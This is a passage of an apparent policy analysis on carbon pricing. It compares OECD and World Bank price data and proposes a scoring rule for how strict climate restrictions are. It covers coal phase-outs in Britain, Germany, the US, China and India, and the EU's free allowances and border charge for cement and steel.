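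Across all 79 countries, the marginal price was 9 euros in electricity and 8 in industry, and the average price was 5 euros in electricity and 3 in industry. Trading systems gave away 91 percent of electricity allowances, largely because China's power plants, which emit about 48 percent of the sector's CO2, received all of theirs free. Power companies in the EU system emit only about 4 percent, but they bought nearly all their allowances at a much higher price, and their payments account for roughly 3 of the 5 euros in electricity's average price.

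Road transport has the highest price because of fuel taxes, which governments also levy to raise revenue and to pay for the damage from accidents, congestion and air pollution. These taxes complicate the idea that restrictions follow cheap substitutes, since drivers paid them long before electric cars became cheap. Governments can evidently tax a product heavily even without a cheap substitute when they have another reason to do so, and drivers who cannot easily switch are a dependable source of revenue.

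The OECD's sector labels can also mislead. The OECD's *Effective carbon rates methodology* counts only CO2 from fuel under agriculture. It puts farm methane in a separate category of other greenhouse gases, along with leaks from oil and gas wells and the CO2 released from limestone in cement making. The rate of 129 euros a tonne for German agriculture is therefore the charge on fuel, and methane from cattle is not charged. The industry row leaves out more than half of cement's emissions because the CO2 from limestone is counted separately. The transport rows exclude international flights and shipping, which produce about 5.5 percent of the world's CO2 from energy use.

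The OECD's other main dataset, the Climate Actions and Policies Measurement Framework, covers many kinds of policy and combines the number of new policies with their stringency. By this measure, climate action grew by only 1 percent in 2024, according to *The Climate Action Monitor 2025* (OECD, 2025). The OECD also says transport lags behind other sectors, even though road fuel has the highest price in its price dataset. One likely reason is that fuel taxes dominate a price index but are only one of many policies in the framework.

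A year later, policy had lost more momentum and governments had withdrawn more policies than before, according to *La OCDE advierte que los países corren riesgo*, a report by the Spanish news agency Europa Press on the OECD's *The Climate Action Monitor 2026* (2026). Support had grown for cutting emissions from electricity, industry, buildings and transport, while policy coverage remained weaker in agriculture, land use and waste.

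The World Bank's most recent report, *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), counts 87 carbon taxes and trading systems, seven more than a year earlier, which cover just over 29 percent of global emissions. The average price is nearly $21 a tonne, twice its level a decade ago. If that average applies only to the covered emissions, the price across all global emissions is about $6. S&P Global reported that the previous year's edition put coverage at around half of emissions from power and industry, with less in other sectors and none in agriculture. That share is well above the OECD's 2023 figure for industry, mainly because of the Chinese expansion.

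### What the Paris goals would require of industry

Current prices show which sectors pay more, but not whether any sector pays enough to meet climate goals. Bataille and colleagues estimated the carbon price heavy industry would need to pay. Their model covers seven products, including steel and cement, plus industrial heat, which together produce about 80 percent of industrial emissions. Each year it picks the cheapest technology for every type of plant. They raised the carbon price until total emissions fit within industry's share of a carbon budget that gives a 66 percent chance of keeping warming below 2°C.

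The price would have to rise to about $250 a tonne by 2050 in high-income countries and China, and to between $100 and $125 elsewhere. The emissions intensity of industry would have to fall by at least 6.1 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent now. All new heavy industry plants would have to be near-zero emitters from 2030 in high-income countries and China, and from 2040 elsewhere.

These prices represent the combined strength of all policies, including subsidies, so they are higher than the restrictions alone would need to be. Comparing $250 with today's prices also exaggerates the shortfall, because the price is reached through a gradual rise. A straight line from zero in 2026 to $250 in 2050 would reach only about $40 in 2030, and European industry's marginal price was already above that in 2023. But the model applies its price to every tonne, so the average price is the closer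 comparison, and that was well below $40, at 22 euros in the EU and 1 euro in China. The model also assumes that fossil fuel prices stay at current levels, and cheaper coal or gas would raise the carbon price needed.

*Mind the Emission Gap* finds that the EU would need an immediate economy-wide carbon price of around 125 euros a tonne to meet its 2030 goal. EU allowances averaged 84 euros in 2023.

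### A scoring rule

Prices and costs cannot measure how strict a ban is. Closing a coal plant costs little when wind and solar are cheap, so a score based on cost would rate a coal ban as lax in the places where the account predicts that governments will adopt one. The rule below therefore also scores the cut that the law requires, whatever it costs. The price thresholds of 30 and 60 euros come from the OECD, and the other thresholds are judgement calls.

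| Points | Cut in the sector's emissions that the law requires within ten years | Marginal price per tonne | Average price per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Under €1 | Under €1 |
| 1 | Under 20% | €1 to €30 | €1 to €30 |
| 2 | 20% to 60% | €30 to €60 | €30 to €60 |
| 3 | Over 60% | Over €60 | Over €60 |

A sector is strictly restricted if it scores 3 on the required cut or the average price, loosely restricted if it scores 0 or 1 on both, and partly restricted otherwise. The marginal price does not affect this classification, but a marginal score above the average score shows that free allowances or a small mandate spare the industry most of the cost.

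Both prices are averages over all of the sector's emissions, including exempt ones. For a mandate, the marginal price is the penalty for missing clean product divided by the tonnes of CO2 that product would have avoided. The average price is the cost of complying or the penalty, whichever is lower, divided by all of the sector's emissions. A cap shared by several sectors does not require a specific cut from any one of them, so only its price counts. General fuel taxes do not count, except in a second score for road transport that shows how much they matter.

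Only rules in force on the scoring date count toward the score. An adopted rule that is not yet in force gets a separate, provisional score, listed with its start date. If legislators postpone it, the record keeps both the old and new dates. A repealed rule drops to zero but stays on the record, because the account also predicts which rules survive.

On the 2023 figures without fuel taxes, EU electricity scores 3 on both marginal and average price, so it counts as strictly restricted. EU industry has a marginal price of about 55 euros and an average price of about 12, so it scores 2 and 1 and counts as loosely restricted. China's power sector scores 1 and 0, and farm methane, which has no carbon price in any of the 79 countries, scores 0 on both.

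## Coal power: restriction where substitutes became cheap

Coal power should be the strongest case for the account, because power companies found cheaper ways to make the same electricity. The first was natural gas, which releases a little under half as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity as coal. Gas is only a partial substitute, but it took much of coal's market long before wind and solar could.

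### Britain's two declines

Britain's coal use fell in two steep drops separated by a long plateau, according to Carbon Brief's *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal*.

| Year | Coal's share of UK electricity | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 65% | Privatised power companies begin to build gas plants |
| 2000 | 32% | Gas output has risen from near zero to almost 150 TWh |
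| 2012 | Nearly 40% | Last full year before the UK carbon tax on power |
| 2015 | 22% | The tax doubles and a minister promises to end coal power by 2025 |
| 2016 | 9% | Old plants have closed under EU air pollution rules |
| 2020 | 1.8% | A year later, the government brings the end date forward to October 2024 |

The first drop in British coal power had little to do with climate policy. Margaret Thatcher's government wanted to end state support for coal and open the electricity industry to competition, and the privatised companies chose efficient new gas turbines because they were cheaper to build and run. EU limits on sulphur emissions, which cause acid rain, also made coal plants more expensive to run. Between the miners' strike of 1984–85 and the sale of British Coal in 1994, the number of miners fell from 250,000 to 7,000.

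Gransaull, Rhodes and Fairbrother (2023), in *Institutions for effective climate policymaking*, argue that this collapse had to come before Britain could pass strong climate laws, above all the Climate Change Act of 2008. It removed the industry with the most to lose and made climate targets look affordable. In the early 1990s officials expected emissions to rise 20 percent by 2000, but emissions fell to 13 percent below their 1990 level. As the forecasts improved, the government adopted a target of a 20 percent cut by 2010.

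The sequence fits the account well, but cheap gas was not enough to persuade business to support climate policy. In 1999, after the mines had closed, the Confederation of British Industry campaigned fiercely against a proposed climate levy. It supported the 2008 act only after years of lobbying by other companies and a government review of the economic costs of climate change.

After 2000, coal's output rose and fell with the price of gas, and only the second drop depended on restrictions. In April 2013 the government introduced the carbon price floor, a tax on power station fuels charged on top of the price of EU allowances. HM Treasury (2011) had planned a combined price of about £16 a tonne in 2013, rising to £30 in 2020, in 2009 prices. According to Barich's *Carbon floor price hits UK coal*, the tax rose from £9.54 to £18.08 a tonne in 2015 and took the combined price to £23. An EU allowance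 therefore cost only about £5.

A carbon price this low could matter because gas was already nearly competitive with coal. Suppose a coal plant spends £20 on fuel per megawatt-hour and emits 0.9 tonnes of CO2, while a gas plant spends £30 and emits 0.4 tonnes. Switching to gas costs an extra £10 and avoids half a tonne, or £20 per tonne avoided. At the combined carbon price before the increase, about £14.50 a tonne, coal power is still cheaper, at £33 per megawatt-hour against £36 for gas. At £23 a tonne, coal power costs £41 and gas power £39, so the gas plant runs first.

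Carbon Brief (2016) called the doubling of the tax a major factor in coal's decline and reported that coal output had fallen by two-thirds that year. Other factors also contributed. Renewable output doubled between 2013 and 2018, electricity demand was falling, and the owners of many old plants closed them by 2015 to avoid paying for pollution controls. The evidence doesn't show precisely how much each factor contributed.

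The government also kept the tax well below the level it had planned. Policy Exchange (2016), a British think tank, says the Treasury capped it at £18 only a year after introducing it, because the gap with the EU price was widening. The capped tax was high enough to replace coal with gas but far below most estimates of the cost of capturing carbon at a power plant.

British bans on coal mostly came after its use had already fallen. Coal's share of electricity had almost halved in three years when the minister Amber Rudd promised in November 2015 to end coal power within ten years. By the time the government moved that date forward, little coal power remained. The last plant, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, closed on 30 September 2024 (Electric Insights, *The UK leads the world in phasing out coal power*, 2024).

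The rule on new plants is harder to fit into this pattern. In 2009 the government announced that nobody could build a coal plant without carbon capture. Gas made the ban easier to bear, but wind and solar were not yet cheap, and renewables supplied only 7 percent of British electricity in 2010. A company still wanted to build a coal plant at Kingsnorth in Kent, and the local council had approved the plans. After a long protest campaign, the company postponed the project in 2009 and cancelled it in 2010. The ban mattered, since Germany and the United States built many coal plants around 2010 and have kept burning coal for longer as a result.

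### The end of free allowances for power

The EU made a similar move at about the same time. Since 2013, power companies in most member states have had to buy all their allowances, while industry has kept many free ones. A few poorer member states could keep giving their power plants some free allowances. Governments agreed on the change in December 2008, when solar panels were still among the most expensive ways to cut carbon, as Turner's account of their price history shows.

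Ending the free allocation of carbon allowances was easier for power companies to bear than it looks, because customers paid part of the cost. Suppose an allowance costs €20 and a gas plant sets the market price of electricity. The gas plant's carbon cost is €8 per megawatt-hour, so the price rises by €8 for every producer. A coal plant with free allowances keeps that €8 as extra profit. If it has to buy the 0.9 allowances it needs per megawatt-hour, it pays €18 and loses €10 overall. In this example, ending free allocation removes an €8 windfall and adds a €10 loss. Power companies could pass on the cost because they faced little foreign competition.

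Governments decided to make power companies pay for every tonne they emitted before wind and solar were cheap, which is a partial counterexample to the account that restrictions follow cheap substitutes. But the rule was weak for years because allowance prices had crashed, particularly after the 2008 financial crisis. At £5 a tonne in 2015, it would have scored 1 out of 3 on average price under the scoring rule. By 2023, when wind and solar were cheap, it scored 3. Legislators in 2008 had not planned for a low price, though. Governments had been willing to impose a heavier charge on coal plants, and the recession reduced it.

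### Germany: paying for the exit

Germany had much more to lose from restricting coal. It built new coal plants in the 2000s, and the government subsidised coal until 2014, which Gransaull and colleagues estimate cost over 5 billion euros a year. Lignite, a low-grade coal from domestic mines, had the support of the utility RWE, one of the country's largest unions, the main business association and politicians in both big parties. In 2015 these groups defeated a proposed charge on old coal plants that would have worked much like a carbon tax.

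By then Germany had spent 15 years building up solar and wind power, but this had weakened coal less than the "green spiral" would suggest. One reason is that Germany was also closing its nuclear plants, so some of the new clean power replaced nuclear power instead of coal. Coal still supplied 28 percent of German electricity in 2019.

That year a government commission agreed on a plan to close every coal plant by 2038, or by 2035 if a later review allowed it, and parliament made the plan law in 2020. Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Prospects for powering past coal*, calculated that the plants due to close in 2022 would be 46 years old on average and those due to close in 2030 would be 41, the usual retirement age for a German coal plant. The plan was more demanding at the end, when the last third of the capacity would close at an average age of only 30.

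To win agreement, the commission recommended 40 billion euros in aid for the mining regions, plus compensation for companies, workers and electricity users. Jewell and colleagues estimated that the phase-out would avoid between 0.6 and 1.6 billion tonnes of CO2 by 2050. The regional aid alone comes to between 25 and 67 euros per tonne avoided. This figure is rough, because some of the money may have come from existing programmes and the aid had purposes besides cutting emissions. But it suggests that closing the coal industry was expensive even where clean electricity had become cheap. The abatement cost excludes losses to miners, their towns and the owners of young plants.

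Germany therefore counts against the strong form of Gransaull and colleagues' argument. They claim that coal's political decline was necessary for strict climate policy in Britain, but Germany legislated a coal exit while its coal industry was still powerful. It acted about five years after Britain set its end date, chose a much later deadline and paid heavily to win consent.

### The United States: decline without a rule

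In the mid-2000s coal supplied about half of American electricity. Then drilling in shale rock made natural gas cheap, and by 2023 coal's share had fallen to about a sixth. No federal limit on carbon dioxide from existing power plants took effect in those years.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to restrict carbon dioxide emissions from power plants in 2015 with the Clean Power Plan, which would have cut them by 32 percent from 2005 levels by 2030. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016, before any company had to comply. Power companies exceeded that cut in 2019 without the plan, mainly by replacing coal with cheap gas and renewables.

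The Clean Power Plan relied on shifting generation from coal plants to cleaner ones, but in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly given the EPA the power to require this. The Biden administration's 2024 replacement therefore relied on measures operators could take at the plant itself. It required coal plants that would run for a long time to capture 90 percent of their carbon dioxide by 2032, and those that would close somewhat sooner to burn 40 percent gas by 2030.

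In effect, the Court barred the EPA from using the cheap substitute as the basis for its rule. Wind, solar and gas plants made it cheap to cut power emissions, but the agency had to base its standards on carbon capture, which is expensive. This gave the next administration its main argument for repeal. The EPA issued the final repeal on 14 September 2026. National Law Review's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Carbon Pollution Standards* (2026) reports that the agency found carbon capture inadequately demonstrated, unreasonably costly and unachievable by 2032. The agency also rejected the gas-burning requirement as another form of generation shifting.

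Vickie Patton, a lawyer for the Environmental Defense Fund, which opposes the repeal, says in AP's *Trump EPA is to eliminate rule that limits planet-warming greenhouse gas emissions* (2026) that clean and affordable technologies are widely available. Her claim and the EPA's can both be true, because the EPA was describing the cost of cleaning up a coal plant and she was describing the cost of replacing one.

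The repeal is partial for now. According to National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026), it takes effect on 16 November 2026 and leaves in place efficiency standards for new gas turbines and some 2015 standards for new plants. The day it issued the repeal, the EPA also proposed to find that it has no authority to regulate greenhouse gases from power plants under the section of the Clean Air Act that it has used since 2015, and to repeal the remaining standards. Comments are due by 2 November. If the proposal survives in court, a later administration would probably need a new law from Congress to set limits again.

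The US government has begun to restrict coal plant closures. Global Energy Monitor's *Boom and Bust Coal 2026* (2026), an annual survey by a group that campaigns for clean energy, counts five plants that federal emergency orders kept open in 2025. Owners kept open 59 percent of the coal units they had planned to retire that year, and the United States was the only major economy where coal generation rose. Cheap alternatives evidently do not guarantee that a government will let coal decline, let alone require it.

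### Did cheap substitutes make restriction possible or unnecessary?

British coal lost about half of its share of electricity generation in the 1990s without any climate rule. Wind, gas and falling demand then made it cheap to restrict the rest, and the government did so. American coal also lost most of its share without a climate rule, but the federal government never restricted what was left.

This difference counts against the claim that a cheap substitute is sufficient. Gas has been cheap in the United States for more than 15 years, near the upper end of the usual lag of 5 to 18 years before carbon pricing. Congress may have had little reason to act in the 2010s because emissions were falling anyway, but that cannot explain why the government now orders companies to keep uncompetitive plants open.

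None of the three countries is a counterexample to the claim that restriction requires a cheap substitute. Britain and Germany both adopted their phase-out dates after alternatives were cheap or nearly so. The EU decision of 2008 and Britain's 2009 rule on new plants come closest to being counterexamples because they came before wind and solar were cheap, but the EU and Britain both knew that power companies could turn to gas.

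### Which countries promise to give up coal

A comparison of many countries is less likely to be distorted by the peculiarities of a few. In 2017 Britain and Canada launched the Powering Past Coal Alliance, whose members promise to close their existing coal plants and build no new ones unless the plants capture their carbon. When Jewell and colleagues studied the alliance in 2019, it had 30 national and 22 regional members, which together had only 4.4 percent of the world's coal capacity. Most members had no coal plants or had long since stopped building them.

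The researchers studied the 69 countries that got at least 1 percent of their electricity from coal, 14 of which were members. They used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to see which of 11 national characteristics were associated with membership. The best simple model used only two, a low share of coal in electricity and a high score for transparent and independent government. Wealthier countries were also more likely to be members, and large coal producers were less likely.

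Members' pledges followed the same pattern. Most members intended to close plants at about the age when owners would have retired them anyway. Jewell and colleagues estimated that the pledges would avoid 1.6 billion tonnes of CO2 by 2050, about 1/150 of the 242 billion tonnes that the world's existing coal plants would emit over their normal lives. The clear exception was the Netherlands, which promised to close three plants that had opened only in 2015.

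These results support a version of the account in which the important cost is that of giving up coal. They are weaker evidence about cheap substitutes, because none of the 11 variables measured the price of wind, solar or gas. The closest was the share of a country's electricity that came from renewables other than hydropower, which had much less effect than coal's share or the quality of government. With only 14 members among 69 countries, the regression also cannot separate the effects of characteristics that tend to go together, such as wealth and good government. It also measures only whether a country joined an alliance, which is a promise and may not lead to action.

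Jewell and colleagues similarly found that low costs make a phase-out pledge more likely but do not guarantee one, because a government close to its coal industry may prefer to prop it up. They expected few large coal users to join soon, and gave only Spain, Germany, Japan, the United States and Australia more than a 5 percent chance of joining.

Membership has since spread further. Global Energy Monitor reports that 37 of the 43 countries in the OECD or the EU now belong. South Korea, which has the world's seventh-largest coal fleet and was not among the five, joined in late 2025 and pledged to end coal power by 2040. Cheaper renewables may explain some of this growth, though the model described membership in 2019 and did not forecast later decisions. Countries have also struggled to keep their promises on schedule. In the EU, 69 percent of the coal capacity due to retire in 2025 stayed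 open, mostly because of delays that began when Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted gas supplies.

### Cheap solar and new coal plants in China and India

China and India are the hardest cases for the idea that cheap substitutes lead to restrictions. Power generation in the two countries accounted for more than 90 percent of the growth in global CO2 emissions between 2015 and 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *Coal power drops in China and India for first time*. Coal generation fell in both countries in 2025, the first simultaneous drop in 52 years, but both kept building coal plants.

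| 2025 | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Change in coal generation | −1.2% | −2.9% |
| Change in coal capacity | +6% | +3.8% |
| New coal plants opened | 78.1 GW | 10 GW |
| New and revived proposals | 161.7 GW | 27.9 GW |

According to Global Energy Monitor, wind and solar met 94 percent of the growth in China's electricity demand, so new coal plants mostly reduced the running hours of old ones. The average Chinese coal plant produced 52 percent of its maximum output, down from 56 percent a year earlier. In India, Global Energy Monitor attributes only about 44 percent of the fall in coal generation to wind and solar, and the rest to mild weather and slower growth in demand.

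Christine Shearer, who leads the survey, told Reccessary, an Asian energy news site, that companies decided to build most of the new capacity years ago, before solar and wind undercut coal. That explains the plants that opened in 2025, many of which Chinese provinces approved after power shortages in 2021 and 2022. But it cannot explain the proposals for new plants, which reached a record in China in 2025.

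Global Energy Monitor suggests that Chinese developers are hurrying to get projects approved before the government limits coal to meet its climate targets. If so, the expected restriction is causing some of the construction. The government also pays coal plants for being available, whether or not they generate power, which protects their owners from competition from cheap solar. The payments keep coal plants available for times such as winter evenings, when solar panels produce nothing, so solar power alone is not a full substitute for coal. This argument is weaker now that batteries are spreading. China added 74 GW of energy storage in 2025, while its peak demand grew by 55 GW.

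Chinese policy has moved away from restriction as clean power has grown. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 drops an earlier pledge to "strictly control" new coal projects and replaces the goal of gradually reducing coal use with one of "promoting a peak". With more than 500 GW of coal capacity in development, any later restriction would have to close young plants, which is what made Germany's last closures expensive. Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*, found few or no precedents for the pace of coal decline that most scenarios limiting warming to 1.5°C require in Asia.

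China and India do not yet refute the claim that cheap substitutes lead to restrictions. Solar power became one of the cheapest options only around 2018, and eight years is within the usual lag before restrictions. If neither country has strict rules on coal by the mid-2030s, that would be strong evidence against the claim. India may never need such rules for new plants, because companies there have proposed more than 100 GW of coal capacity but began building only 2.4 GW in 2025.

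## Cement and steel in the EU: free allowances and the border charge

Cement and steel plants have been in the EU's emissions trading system since it began in 2005, but, unlike power companies, they still get most of their allowances free. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive amending Directive 2003/87/EC and Decision (EU) 2015/1814* (2026), free allowances since 2013 have been worth €255 billion, while sales of the rest have raised more than €270 billion.

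### How a factory gets free allowances

A plant's free allocation for a year is the product of four numbers:

free allowances = benchmark × output × leakage share × CBAM factor

The benchmark is the average amount of CO2 that the most efficient 10 percent of EU plants emit per tonne of product. There are 52 product benchmarks, plus fallback values for heat and fuel use, according to *The revision of the EU Emissions Trading System* (2026), a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman. The trade publication CemNet reports that the rules for cement makers are based mainly on how much clinker they produce. Every plant making the same product has the same benchmark, so a very efficient plant can cover all its emissions with free allowances, while an older one has to buy the allowances it lacks.

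The leakage share depends on how likely production is to move to places with weaker rules, though economists dispute the size of this risk. Sectors that the Commission considers highly exposed, including cement and steel, have a share of 100 percent until 2030. The share for less exposed sectors falls to zero by 2030.

The Commission also lowers the benchmarks as the best plants improve. It adopted the values for 2026 to 2030 in June 2026, and A&O Shearman expects them to reduce free allocation by more than 16 percent on average compared with 2021. The Austrian newspaper Kurier, in *Europas Industrie darf künftig mehr CO2 ausstoßen*, reports that the same values give industry more than 50 million extra free allowances, worth about €4 billion. These are presumably extra compared with a stricter update that industry had feared.

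The CBAM factor applies only to sectors covered by the EU's border charge, and it shrinks every year.

### The schedule for the border charge

The carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) charges importers for the emissions released in producing cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity abroad. Importers have to buy certificates at a price tied to that of EU allowances (Mondaq, 2026), but they can deduct a carbon price already paid abroad. For iron and steel, the charge initially covers the plant's direct emissions but not those from generating the electricity it uses.

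The charge applies to goods imported since 1 January 2026 and is meant to replace free allowances gradually. While EU plants still get most of their allowances free, importers get a matching discount. As the free share shrinks, both pay for more of their emissions. *Proposed CBAM factor relaxation maintains import risk* (2026), by Eurometal, the association of European steel distributors, sets out the schedule in law and the slower one the Commission proposed on 17 July 2026.

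| Year | Share of free allocation kept, current law | Share kept, July 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 2027 | 95% | 95% |
| 2028 | 90% | 91.5% |
| 2029 | 77.5% | 81% |
| 2030 | 51.5% | 59% |
| 2031 | 39% | 48% |
| 2032 | 26.5% | 37.5% |
| 2033 | 14% | 27% |
| 2034 to 2037 | 0% | 15% |
| 2038 | 0% | 0% |

The legislators who agreed the current schedule in 2023 left the largest cuts to their successors. Plants lose 10 percent of their free allocation by 2028, then another 26 percentage points in 2030 alone. From 2028, the Commission's proposal would give back 15 percent of whatever the law has withdrawn. In 2030, when the law withdraws 48.5 percent, plants would get back about 7 percentage points.

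Sectors covered by CBAM received about 54 percent of all free allocation between 2021 and 2025, according to SteelOrbis (2026), a steel news service reporting on the Commission's annual carbon market review. The current schedule would move about 211 million allowances from these sectors to the Innovation Fund, which supports new clean technology, between 2026 and 2030. If output and benchmarks stayed constant, the July proposal would return about 30 million of them to the plants.

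### What one clinker plant would pay

A hypothetical plant makes a million tonnes of clinker a year and emits 0.8 tonnes of CO2 per tonne, or 800,000 tonnes in all. If the benchmark is 0.7 allowances per tonne and the leakage share is 100 percent, the plant would get 700,000 free allowances without CBAM. The example assumes a constant allowance price of €80, which is close to recent prices. Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026) gave €78.58 on the day of the proposal, and Euractiv's *Un député européen souhaite faciliter la décarbonisation industrielle à court terme* (2026) gave about €85 in September.

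| Year and rules | Free allowances | Allowances bought | Cost per tonne of clinker | Average price per tonne of CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, current law and proposal | 682,500 | 117,500 | €9.40 | €11.75 |
| 2030, current law | 360,500 | 439,500 | €35.16 | €43.95 |
| 2030, proposal | 413,000 | 387,000 | €30.96 | €38.70 |
| 2034, current law | 0 | 800,000 | €64.00 | €80.00 |
| 2034, proposal | 105,000 | 695,000 | €55.60 | €69.50 |

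Under current law, the plant's carbon cost rises almost sevenfold in eight years. If cement is three-quarters clinker, a carbon cost of €64 per tonne of clinker adds €48 to the cost of a tonne of cement, roughly half the ordinary price implied by the Energy Transitions Commission's figures. The July proposal would save the plant about €4 per tonne of clinker in 2030 and €8 in 2034.

A cement maker saves the net carbon cost of each tonne of clinker it replaces with another material. In 2026 it hands in 0.8 fewer allowances per tonne replaced but also receives 0.6825 fewer free ones, so it gains only €9.40. By 2034 it would gain €64 under current law. The phase-out of free allowances matters less for carbon capture, because the plant's marginal price stays at €80 per tonne of CO2 throughout.

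The allowance price could easily matter more than the choice of schedule. Eurometal quotes a forecast by the analysts CAMIRO that allowances will cost more than €200 after 2033. At €200, the plant would pay €160 per tonne of clinker in 2034 under current law and €139 under the proposal. If the benchmark fell from 0.7 to 0.6 by 2030, the plant would lose slightly more than it gained from the slower schedule.

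### Free allowances in return for investment

From 2031, the Commission would also require companies receiving free allowances to spend at least as much on decarbonisation in the EU as those allowances were worth over a five-year period. National authorities would release 80 percent of the allowances in annual instalments once they had approved the company's plan, and the rest once they had confirmed the spending and a significant cut in the plant's emissions. The most efficient 10 percent of plants would be exempt, and companies that moved production out of the EU would have to return their allowances.

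The environmental group Clean Air Task Force supports the principle but thinks the condition is too weak. In *EU Emissions Trading System* (2026), it points out that only the last 20 percent depends on results. If a company's plan failed, authorities could not reclaim the first 80 percent unless the company moved production abroad. They might also take until 2037 to settle the last 20 percent for the first period.

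For the clinker plant, the incentive could be weak. Between 2031 and 2035 the plant would be entitled to 997,500 free allowances, worth about €80 million at €80 each. A company that won approval for a plan and then built nothing would keep about €64 million and lose €16 million. Even the full €80 million would pay for less than a tenth of the hypothetical billion-euro capture plant described earlier. Companies can also count running costs towards the spending rule, so a firm could probably meet it without fundamentally changing its kiln.

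The EU already attaches some conditions to free allowances. Since the 2023 reform, companies have had to act on energy audits, and the least efficient 20 percent of plants have had to write climate-neutrality plans. Clean Air Task Force says these conditions have given companies very little incentive to decarbonise.

### The other changes under negotiation

In November 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to give industry about 121 million more free allowances between 2026 and 2030. At €80 each, these would be worth almost €10 billion. According to SteelOrbis, the total consists of 88 million that the Commission had proposed, 28 million that had gone unallocated, and 5 million for sectors at high risk of carbon leakage. The 28 million had gone unallocated because plants failed to meet requirements such as those on energy audits and climate-neutrality plans.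 Industry as a whole would recover what individual companies had forfeited, which sets a poor precedent for the tougher conditions planned from 2031.

The agreement mainly concerns plants whose allowances depend on the heat and fuel benchmarks, so the clinker plant would gain nothing from the higher benchmarks. ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026), from a forum of governments with carbon markets, reports that the Commission excluded oil and gas activities from this change. The extra allowances still equal more than half of the 211 million that CBAM withdraws over the same period, though some go to different plants. The Council and Parliament must still formally endorse the deal before it can become law.

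The wider July proposal is further from adoption. Ireland, which chairs the Council's meetings, wants governments to agree on a position by mid-December, and EU leaders want a final text by the end of March 2027. Parliament's lead negotiator, the German conservative Peter Liese, published a preliminary draft on 11 September. Euractiv reports that he wants to slow the fall in the supply of allowances and let factories and power plants emit more than planned until 2035. Parliament has not yet adopted a position.

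The border charge now covers steel but not most products made from it, so a foreign manufacturer could avoid the charge by turning the steel into washing machines before exporting it to the EU. In December 2025, the European Commission separately proposed closing part of this gap. Its *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2023/956* (2025) would add 180 products that use a lot of steel or aluminium, including industrial radiators and casting machines, from 2028, according to SteelOrbis. The Council's presidency circulated a compromise text in March 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2023/956* (2026), and Parliament's committees have suggested their own changes. Eurometal described the plan as still in the early stages of the legislative process, so the 180 products remain outside the charge.

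### Why officials and producers want more time

The Commission justifies the July proposal partly on grounds of competitiveness, because Russia's war against Ukraine and conflict in the Middle East have raised energy prices and heavy industry is struggling with foreign competition. Officials also worried about how quickly the cap, the total number of allowances, was shrinking. It now falls by 4.3 percent a year and at that pace would reach zero around 2040, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026). The proposal would slow the decline to 3.7 percent a year from 2031 and 1.7 percent from 2036.

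The Commission admits that free allocation and the surrounding rules have not brought about fundamental change in sectors such as steel, cement and chemicals. It expects that clean industrial projects will lack a business case strong enough to secure financing for some time. Only about 5 percent of the revenue from selling allowances directly supports decarbonisation in sectors such as steel, chemicals and fertilisers, although industry produces about 47 percent of the emissions in the trading system. The Commission therefore wants to create an Industrial Decarbonisation Bank with about €100 billion, of which about €30 billion would be available between 2028 and 2030.

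Cement makers say that money alone will not solve their problem, because a plant that captures its CO2 also needs a pipeline or ship to take it away and somewhere to store it. CemNet reports that this infrastructure has developed more slowly than planned. Dominik von Achten, chief executive of Heidelberg Materials, compared capture equipment to a car that his company is happy to build, but added that "we cannot build the roads on top". The lack of infrastructure is a better argument for delay than the price of capture equipment, because a cement maker cannot fix it by spending more on its own plant. But free allowances do not provide the infrastructure either, and a later deadline may weaken the pressure on governments to build it.

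The steel lobby Eurofer argues that the steep cut in free allowances around 2029 and 2030 remains largely unchanged, according to Eurometal's *EC proposes extending free ETS allowances for CBAM sectors until 2038*. The schedule supports this, since the drop between those two years would shrink only from 26 points to 22. Eurofer also fears a large reduction in the main steel benchmark in 2031.

Exports are a more fundamental problem. The border charge protects EU producers at home, but a steelmaker that sells abroad loses its free allowances and competes with firms that pay no carbon price. The Commission has proposed a temporary fund to repay part of these costs, but Eurofer says a lasting solution is missing. The cement lobby, by contrast, still supports ending free allowances, on the condition that the border charge is "watertight" for both imports and exports, according to Eurometal's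 *Industry, NGOs, MEPs unconvinced by ETS proposals on CBAM tax*.

### The case against more free allowances

Sandbag, a climate think tank in Brussels, argues that the border charge (CBAM) already gives producers much of the protection that free allowances were meant to provide, because EU steelmakers can raise their own prices when imports become more expensive. *EU ETS amendments* (Neder 2026), Sandbag's summary of its position, cites market analysts who recorded price rises in January 2026 of €13 per tonne for flat steel and €9 for long steel. CBAM removes only about €230 million of free allocation from the steel industry in 2026, or less than €2 per tonne across roughly 130 million tonnes of annual EU production.

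If these price rises last, EU mills as a group are gaining from the border charge while still receiving most of their allowances free. One month of prices is weak evidence, because steel prices also respond to demand, energy costs and import quotas. Exporters would gain little, because they cannot raise prices in foreign markets.

Other groups object to the effect on emissions. *Q&A* (Dwyer, 2026), a Carbon Brief article, reports an estimate by WWF and other analysts that the July package would allow around 2 billion extra tonnes of emissions. Most of that presumably comes from the slower fall in the cap, since free allowances change who pays for emissions but don't raise the total. The European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups, argues in *Commission caves to industrial laggards, weakening EU carbon market* (2026) that the proposal rewards polluters and undermines companies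 that have invested in fossil-free production.

Governments disagree along similar lines. Reuters reports that Italy and Poland pressed for relief, while Spain warned that weakening the system would punish companies that had cut their emissions early. Ten countries, Italy and Poland among them, opposed parts of the plan, including the conditions on free allowances.

### Restriction before a cheap substitute?

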